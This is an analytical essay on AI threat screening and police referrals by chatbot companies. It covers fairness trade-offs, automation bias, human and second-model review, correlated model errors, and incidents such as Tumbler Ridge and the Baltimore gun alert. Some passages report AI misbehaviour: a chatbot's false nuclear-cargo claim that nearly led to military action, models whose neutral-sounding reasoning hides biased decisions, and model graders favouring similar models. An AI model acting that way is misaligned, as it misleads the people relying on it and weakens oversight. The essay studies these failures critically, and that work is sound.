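Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance can remove the disparity, and that adjusting thresholds cannot. This is true if the same threshold applies to everyone, but requiring three matches in the first neighbourhood and six in the second would make the false-positive rates nearly equal, at 1.4% and 1.7%. However, the system would then miss more of the real threats in the second neighbourhood, and treating people differently by address may be unfair or illegal.

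Immigrants, people on benefits and people who live in heavily policed areas tend to have longer government files. Novak has a visa file, unlike his American classmates, so a model that reads everything the government holds has more material that could lead it to flag him.

### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Disparities can also arise when one group contains a higher share of threats, or when the records suggest that it does. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been classed as higher risk. Critics replied that the comparison ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that such a gap arises when a given score corresponds to the same chance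 of reoffending in both groups but the groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose a system has a precision and a recall of 60% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats (prevalence) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Threats flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Harmless people flagged | 40 | 80 |
| All harmless people | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 4.4% | 10% |

The system catches the same share of threats in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be right. Yet a harmless person in group B is more than twice as likely to get one. In general:

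false-positive rate = recall × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

If a model has the same recall and precision in two groups but threats are more common in one, its false-positive rate must be higher in that group. This is true even when threats are rare. If one group has one threat per 100,000 people and the other has two, the second group's false-positive rate is twice as high.

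Changing the system to lower group B's false-positive rate would shift the inequality to precision. If that rate fell to 4.4% and recall stayed at 60%, precision in group B would rise to 77%, and a flag on someone in group A would be less likely to be right than a flag on someone in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that the average score equals the group's prevalence, p. Suppose also that real threats have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that harmless people have the same average score, y. Then:

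p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This can hold for two different values of p only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model never makes a mistake. So an imperfect model can meet all these conditions only if the two groups have the same prevalence.

### Which equality should win

Supporters of equal precision or calibration want a flag to indicate the same likelihood of threat in every group. Otherwise, officials would have a reason to take flags on one group more seriously. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that equalising error rates reduces public safety somewhat, because a court would have to release higher-risk people from one group or detain lower-risk people from another. Supporters of equal false-positive rates argue that someone who has done nothing should not face a higher risk of investigation because other members of their group have committed crimes.

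Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the supposed cost of fairness to public safety. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, which also depend on where the police look. If the police investigated one group twice as thoroughly as another, its recorded reoffending rate could be twice as high even if both groups committed the same number of crimes. They analysed the COMPAS data and concluded that race itself raised people's scores and that common statistical models made the bias in the data worse. A model that agrees less with arrest records might therefore be no worse at predicting crime. This is a good objection to treating arrests as an accurate record of crime, but it doesn't establish how accurate a corrected score would be because, as they note, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes.

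The case for equal false-positive rates is stronger in mass screening. If precision is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in another, an official should treat a flag as a weak lead in both, and nearly everyone burdened by a flag is harmless. Equal precision matters more when a flag helps decide whether someone goes to jail.

### What reduces the gaps

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy, but one of the least reliable. Guey and colleagues had instructed the models to consider only the incident, yet irrelevant details still changed the answers. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex, but this did not close the gap for women. It also made Hy4 miss more hate speech against immigrants, because the definition didn't list them.

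*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that instructions against bias failed under realistic hiring conditions, but altering the models' internal activity greatly reduced bias. This lowered general ability by less than 0.5% in some models and by up to 3.7% in others. Reading the models' written reasoning did not expose the bias, because the reasoning sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from a sensible explanation of Novak's flag that his nationality played no part.

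Limiting a model to summaries may also reduce bias. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found bias when models had to make decisions but not when they summarised text. This is a reason to prefer tools that write summaries, such as the one ICE uses for tips, over tools that give scores, although a summary free of group bias can still include an arrest that never happened.

*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined bias in software that models write to make decisions about people. Restricting which personal characteristics the software could use did not reliably fix the bias, but showing the models worked examples of unbiased reasoning reduced it.

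Developers can also compare many models and choose a fairer one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) did this with simple statistical models of reoffending, not language models. Among those that performed within 1% of the best, the researchers found one whose error rates differed by at most five percentage points between any two groups. A five-point gap is still large in mass screening. If it were in false-positive rates, a group of 10 million harmless people would receive 500,000 more wrong flags than another group of the same size.

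## Does a second check by a person or another model catch the mistakes?

A good second check can remove most of the wrong flags and still leave a list of mostly harmless people. In the example of 100 million people, the model flags 990 real threats and 999,990 harmless people. Suppose analysts review every flag and confirm 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless people. The list would then contain 891 real threats and about 50,000 harmless people. If the analysts defer to the model, they might confirm 30% of the harmless people, or about 300,000.

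| | Before review | Careful review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats on the list | 990 | 891 | 891 |
| Harmless people on the list | 999,990 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Careful analysts clear about 950,000 harmless people but also dismiss 99 real threats. The effect on precision depends on how much more often they confirm a threat than a harmless person:

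odds after review = odds before review × (share of threats confirmed ÷ share of harmless people confirmed)

Before review, the odds that a flag is right are about 1 to 1,010. Confirmation by a careful analyst multiplies those odds by 18 (90 ÷ 5), to about 1 to 56. Confirmation by a deferential analyst only triples them, and confirmation by an analyst who confirms everything doesn't change them.

An agency can't learn how often its analysts misjudge flagged files by testing them on ordinary ones. When a harmless person's file reaches an analyst, the model has already mistaken that person for a threat, and many such files would look alarming to a human too.

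Reviewers also have limited time. At an hour per file, the review would take a million working hours. An agency with 50 analysts who each work 1,800 hours a year could spend about five minutes on each file. Each analyst would read 20,000 files a year, of which about 20 would concern real threats.

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading files is a different task, but analysts who are used to false alarms could plausibly start dismissing real threats too.

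### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, tested for it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to get some of the puzzles wrong.

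In the first of three experiments, access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 15 points when its answer was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy.

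The experiment shows that people often fail to notice a chatbot's bad advice. Nobody told the participants beforehand which of its answers were false, so Defense One (2026), a news site about the US military, overstated the result when it reported that users rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong".

A hiring experiment is closer to threat screening, because the participants were judging people. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of decisions. The advice influenced even people who thought it was poor.

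Professional training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%.

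The design of the review also affects how many mistakes it catches. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI found more errors. An agency that makes analysts write a justification for clearing someone, but lets them confirm a flag with one click, may therefore get more confirmations.

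None of these experiments tested trained analysts on real threat files, so the 30% in the table is only an illustration. But the participants all had less to fear from disagreeing with the machine than a police analyst would.

### Why a written explanation is hard to reject

A model's explanations can make a reviewer more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people a model's answers to factual questions, some with explanations and some without. The explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

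An analyst learns almost nothing from Novak's score of 82, so she has to open the file and form her own view. If she is instead given a paragraph that mentions an arrest, chemicals at home and online threats, she has a view before she opens the file. To reject it, she would have to notice what the paragraph leaves out, such as the existence of a second Peter Novak. She also can't judge the paragraph by how well it is written, as she often could with a careless officer's report, because a language model describes an invented arrest as fluently as a real one.

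Unlike a score, a written explanation contains claims an analyst can check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. If every line in Novak's summary linked to the original record, the analyst could, if she had time, open the Nevada file and see that it gives a different address.

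She also has to consider what happens to her if she is wrong. If she clears Novak and he attacks someone, investigators will find her name on the decision. But if she confirms the flag and he is harmless, probably nobody will find out, because a police visit may appear to have deterred him. At odds of 1 to 1,010 that he is a threat, confirming is safer for her if she fears a missed attack more than about 1,010 times as much as a wrongful confirmation. An analyst could easily feel that way if she expects one missed attack to end her career and a wrongful confirmation to have no consequences for her.

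An analyst can also have an incentive to clear people if she must spend a week investigating each one she confirms as a threat.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and company policies, including the EU's AI Act, rely on a human check. OpenAI has people review flagged conversations before it refers a user to the police. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such government policies and argued that they can do harm.

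He argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling which is which. He also argues that when a policy promises that a human will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, although that official had little chance of spotting the error.

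Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

The best evidence that people can catch some of a model's mistakes comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff used a statistical risk score, not a language model, to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

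Cheng and colleagues studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation, but the gap was nine points when workers made the decisions. The smaller gap shows that the workers weren't simply approving the score, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

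Unlike many reviewers, the hotline workers had information about the allegation that the score did not use, so they could notice when the two did not fit. An analyst who sees only a model's summary has nothing to compare it with. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is consistent with this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to bring gains on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

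Allegheny County's experience shows that human review can work. This is consistent with Green's proposal, which only requires an agency to test its reviewers before relying on them, and the county's experience suggests that some would pass. His second step is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise a human check.

### Asking a second model

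A second language model is much cheaper than 500 analysts and has no career at stake. Suppose it also catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. If its errors are independent of the first model's, 10,000 of the 999,990 wrong flags remain, along with 980 correct ones, and precision rises to about 9%. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, 500,000 wrong flags remain and precision is 0.2%.

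Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys its second model from a different company may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

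*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. When one model graded another's answers, it gave higher marks to models that resembled it, which makes a similar model a less reliable reviewer.

These studies used general test questions, so they don't measure how many wrong flags on real people a second model would repeat. That probably depends on whether the first model's errors were random or came from the files. A second model could clear Novak if the first had flagged him at random, but it would still find his namesake's arrest in his folder and could flag him for that.

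A second model is likely to be more useful if it gets a different task or information from the first. The agency could ask it to compare each line of the summary with the original record, or to list the evidence that the arrest belongs to someone else, rather than ask whether Novak is dangerous. The agency could also withhold the first model's conclusion. It would still have to test whether this works by counting how many known errors the second model finds.

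### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A second check can be correct and still fail to protect the person flagged. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's cameras used Omnilert's gun-detection software. The software analyzes images, so its mistake is not evidence about language models, but what followed could happen after any kind of flag.

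Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert came at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department safety specialist had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

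Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found only the crisp packet. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers came to doubt the alert, but they had already drawn their guns.

A person may also have checked the image earlier. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff normally review alerts before school security staff receive them. If they did so that evening, one person passed the image as a possible gun and others rejected it within two minutes.

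Under the district's procedure, only its safety department should call the police. But other administrators also received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so a person outside the review could act on an alert that the reviewers had already dismissed. The description the police received also made the danger sound more certain, changing a possible gun in a camera image to a suspicious person with a weapon.

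Baltimore County Public Schools responded by adding reminders about these signals to its annual safety training and telling administrators to take concerns to senior safety or school officials. The system still depends on a frightened principal remembering the procedure. Withholding the alert from everyone else until the reviewers have confirmed it would be safer, but it would delay the warning if the gun were real.

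Allen and three other teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the false alert led to an armed response because of gaps in how officials communicated and acted on its cancellation, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

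An agency that clears Novak could face the same difficulty. If it has already sent his flag to a police force and an airline, it must also make sure that both receive the correction and act on it.

### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). The error concerned a ship's cargo rather than a person, but it shows how a language model's false statement can pass through several people.

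*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. With further help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military distributed it.

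The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, two said aircraft were already in the air, and one said the report "almost started a war". Officials looked into the report more closely just before the operation was due to begin and discovered the chatbot's mistake, according to the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

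That judgement comes from a single anonymous source, and nobody can know how China would have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, which chatbot the analyst used, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. We therefore can't tell whether a better model would have avoided the error.

The analyst was the first human check and missed the false claim. The second use of AI may have made matters worse by putting a chatbot's guess into the same format as intelligence that people had verified. The officials who stopped the operation checked what the finished text was based on, which the experiments suggest reviewers often fail to do. They learned of the chatbot's role only then, which suggests that the report had not disclosed it to the people preparing to act.

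The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* also reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to officials who spoke to CNN. An analyst who receives a report from another command may therefore not know what checks it went through or whether a language model wrote it.

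## What does a wrong flag cost, and how is it weighed against a missed threat?

If an analyst opens Peter Novak's file, sees that the Nevada arrest belongs to another man and closes the case, the wrong flag has taken a few minutes of her time and some of his privacy. Most of the harm comes when someone acts on a flag. An officer may question Novak at his door or at the border, or police may detain him. If the government revokes his visa, he loses his doctorate and his right to stay. A flag for fraud can stop a family's benefits while an investigator checks the claim. A watchlist entry may be the hardest to undo, because Novak might notice only that border officers keep stopping him, and he would have to challenge an entry that no agency will confirm.

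Wrong flags also affect people who were never flagged. If chemists hear that a question about phosphine brought police to Novak's door, some will stop asking chatbots about toxic gases, even when a cylinder is leaking. There is some evidence that people censor themselves this way. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's internet surveillance in June 2013 (*Chilling Effects*, 2016). Page counts can't show why any particular reader stayed away, but very few of those readers can have been terrorists.

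### Monitoring software in schools

Schools provide some of the few public counts of false alarms. Gaggle is a commercial tool that monitors what pupils write on school accounts and devices. In Lawrence, Kansas, it raised over 1,200 alerts in ten months, and about two-thirds were non-issues, according to Wilkins in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*. Its precision was therefore about one-third.

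Wilkins calls Gaggle an AI system but does not identify it as a language model, and the mother of one arrested pupil complained that the technology picks out words and ignores their context. The Lawrence figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a language model would be wrong. The way schools and police responded to alerts is more relevant, because they would have to respond to a language model's alerts too.

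A wrong alert does little harm if a teacher reads the message and drops the matter. But states such as Tennessee and Florida require schools to tell the police when a pupil hints at violence in any form. In Tennessee, police arrested an eighth-grade girl who had replied "On Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" when friends teased her about looking Mexican. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in jail. The message was ugly, and software that looks for threatening language correctly flagged it. The mistake was to treat it as a plan, and the same mistake could get Novak into trouble for his volleyball post.

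In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 pupils over four years. Police either arrested at least 72 of them (about one in seven) or sent them to hospital against their will under the Baker Act, a state law on involuntary psychiatric examination. The 72 may include children who were in real danger, and the county's total doesn't count them separately, although the headline of Wilkins's article describes such arrests as wrongful. Even a justified examination can do harm. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember it as traumatic.

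Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence school board, defended monitoring in 2024 by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." The monitoring flags two non-issues for every real problem. That trade could easily be worth it if an alert leads to a quiet talk with a counsellor, but it is much harder to defend if the alert leads to a night in jail, particularly as Wilkins finds little evidence that such software has made American schools less violent.

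### How a wrong flag spreads

In November 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form, ticked the wrong boxes and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Two months later, police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport and held her for about two hours. The State Department revoked her student visa the same month. She sued, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

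The judgment in Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security (2014), a case that did not involve a language model, explains why a wrong flag is hard to remove. The judge wrote that bad information in the central watchlist can spread through the government's linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government, which had by then conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat, to trace the mistake through its records and correct it.

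A flag on Novak could spread in the same way. Suppose his agency shares it with five others and later withdraws it, and each of the five has a 90% chance of deleting its copy. If those chances are independent, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one agency keeps the flag, and Novak probably won't know which.

Copying can also remove the caveats attached to the original. The first agency may know that 82 is an unreviewed score from a model that is usually wrong, while the fifth sees only "possible threat". An official who finds Novak's name in three databases may think that three agencies suspect him, when two of them only copied the third's record. A language model that summarises all three records could make the same mistake and describe him as "flagged by multiple agencies", which would be literally true but misleading.

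### When the odds justify acting

Whether to act on a flag depends on how likely it is to be right and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, W the cost of acting against someone harmless, and M the cost of not acting against a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

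p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrong action, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), so an official should act when the probability that the person is a threat is above 10%.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the values a policy implies. In the example of 100 million people, precision was about 0.1%, with 1,010 harmless people flagged for each real threat. An agency that acted on every flag would be treating one missed threat as at least 1,010 times as bad as one wrong action. Many people would accept that ratio if the threat is a mass shooting and the action is a polite conversation at the person's door. If the action is a month in detention, harmless people would spend a total of 84 years detained for each threat caught.

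Criminal courts, by contrast, treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes W ten times as large as M, and a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

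Different actions need different probabilities. The costs in this table are invented, with a missed threat set at 1,000,000:

| Action | Cost if the person is harmless | Justified above a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the person's file | 100 | 0.01% |
| A visit from an officer | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| Revoking a visa | 200,000 | 17% |

With these costs, a flag that has a 0.1% chance of being right justifies opening Novak's file but not sending an officer. If careful analysts then confirm the flag, the probability rises to 1.8%, which justifies a visit but is far too low to justify revoking his visa. Reading the files of people the model didn't flag isn't worthwhile, because fewer than 0.001% of them are threats.

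An agency could easily get W and M wrong. M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a visit from an officer would stop just one attacker in ten, the agency could justify acting on every flag only if it considered an attack 10,100 times as bad as a wrong visit. W should include rare disasters, such as an officer killing a harmless person. Taki Allen faced that risk when officers pointed guns at him over a packet of crisps. If one visit in 100,000 ended in such a death, ten people would die in a million visits.

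Average precision across all flags can hide a large number that aren't worth acting on. Suppose, as before, that the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 300 real threats, or 32 harmless people for each threat. The remaining 991,000 flagged people include 690 threats, or about 1,435 harmless people for each one. An agency that thinks a missed threat is 1,100 times as bad as a wrong visit might look at the overall ratio of 1,010 harmless people per threat and visit everyone. By its own values, it should visit only the first group. To choose the threshold well, the agency needs to know how likely people scoring just above it are to be threats, but language models' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated.

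Officials choose the values of W and M that go into the formula, and the harmless people who would suffer from a wrong action have no say. There is also a moral objection to using the formula for severe actions. Someone who believes that the state must never knowingly lock up innocent people to prevent crimes by others will reject a policy of detaining 1,010 harmless people to catch one attacker, whatever the attacker might do.

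### From a chat to a police report

The companies that run chatbots now have to make this choice about real users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can lead to a police report:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These include blocklists, software that recognises copies of known files, classifiers that sort text into categories, and language models that reason in steps.
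2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation together with the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators look more closely at a small number of serious cases and assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

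This sequence follows the cost formula, because OpenAI takes the most harmful action only after several checks have raised the probability that the threat is real. The sequence could also clear Novak, since a reviewer who reads his question about phosphine alongside earlier messages about his laboratory would probably dismiss the flag. If he asked it from a new account, the reviewer would have much less context.

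Users can appeal against a ban. An appeal could restore Novak's account, but it couldn't recall officers who were already at his door.

The human checks also take time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A backlog makes both missed threats and wrong flags more likely, because a reviewer may reach a real threat only after the attack, and a hurried reviewer has less time to notice that a message is a joke or part of a novel.

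Anthropic has a similar process. In October 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

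The public evidence doesn't show whether she would have attacked anyone. A conviction wouldn't settle this, because the offence is making the threat. If companies counted such convictions as proof that their referrals were right, they would be measuring how well they find people who write threats, which is much easier than finding people who will carry them out.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI widened its criteria for calling the police after a case in which it had decided not to call them. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Several employees urged their supervisors to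 contact the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Declined to Alert Police After ChatGPT Flagged Suspect’s Violent Plans*.

OpenAI banned the account, but management decided against telling anyone outside the company. A spokesperson later said the activity had not reached the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", The Decoder reports. On 10 February 2026 the account holder carried out a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

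The software had flagged the right person eight months before the attack, so a more accurate detector would not have changed the outcome. A lower threshold for calling the police might have, though nobody can know what officers would have done with the report.

It is also unclear how much the chats should have worried OpenAI at the time, because OpenAI has not published how many other users described gun violence for several days and never hurt anyone. If 50 users had such chats and one became an attacker, reporting all of them would have meant 49 wrong reports. Most people would accept that for a chance to prevent a school shooting. If there were 50,000, the same policy would have sent police to 49,999 harmless people, including novelists and frightened teenagers.

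OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly, and the company said it had strengthened its referral rules, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. The test in the April policy still uses the words "imminent and credible", but OpenAI says its criteria for meeting that test are now flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. This makes it easier to report someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but also someone who is angry, vague and harmless.

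Families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits by then or soon after, and 30 more followed by early September. OpenAI now faces more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Later in September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

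### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. It announced the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries were involved, the number of arrests, or a figure for any earlier quarter.

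The false-positive rate must be very low, though nobody can calculate it exactly without the number of harmless users. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users. Even if all 200 referrals were wrong, OpenAI would have reported only one harmless user in 4 million that quarter. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a very low false-positive rate even if every report it made was a mistake. Precision, the share of reported people who were in fact dangerous, is more informative here. It could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because OpenAI has not said how many of the 200 people turned out to be dangerous.

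Outsiders also can't tell whether the wider criteria are an improvement, because only OpenAI has the real numbers. As an invented example, suppose the old criteria would have produced 50 referrals, 20 of them about real threats, and the new ones produced 200, with 30 about real threats. Overall precision would have fallen from 40% to 15%. Comparing the extra referrals with the extra threats is more useful. The new criteria would have caught ten more threats but produced 140 more wrong reports, or 14 for each extra threat.

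Referrals are also the last step of a longer process, and the earlier steps probably affect many more people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no count of banned accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, but no count of referrals about violence. The company has promised a safety report for early 2027 that may fill some of these gaps.

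OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals work. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August on the condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

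His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This complaint is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because the replies could show, for example, whether he was using ChatGPT to write fiction or whether it had encouraged him. The dates imply that police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter in which it made the 200 referrals.

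The other story was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. A Korean news article, 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida arrest that may be the same one. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded her hobbies and the places she often went, and he described waiting for her with a gun in a sports centre car park. He also said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, though his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

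OpenAI reported a user to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He paid $100,000 in bail, lost his job at an investment bank and pleaded guilty. The court gave him eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. His case is the strongest public evidence that such reports can find dangerous people, because he named a victim, set a deadline and had learned her habits. But two or three arrests chosen by a company or the press can't show how often the company's referrals are wrong. A user whom the police visited and quickly cleared probably wouldn't appear in the news, and might not want the publicity.

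### Should companies report more users or fewer?

The main reason to report more is that a missed attack can't be undone, and the company may be the only one that knows about the plan. The company also has better evidence than an agency gets from screening the public. A chatbot user who describes a plan to kill someone has said it in his own words, whereas Novak became a suspect through a joke and another man's arrest. After several rounds of review, enough of the remaining cases could be real threats to justify a visit from an officer, even if most are false alarms.

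The police can also find out things that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has attacked someone before. A company that waits until it is sure may therefore be asking its reviewers questions that a police officer could answer with a phone call. Companies also face public pressure not to wait. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to keep their chatbots from encouraging gun violence, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

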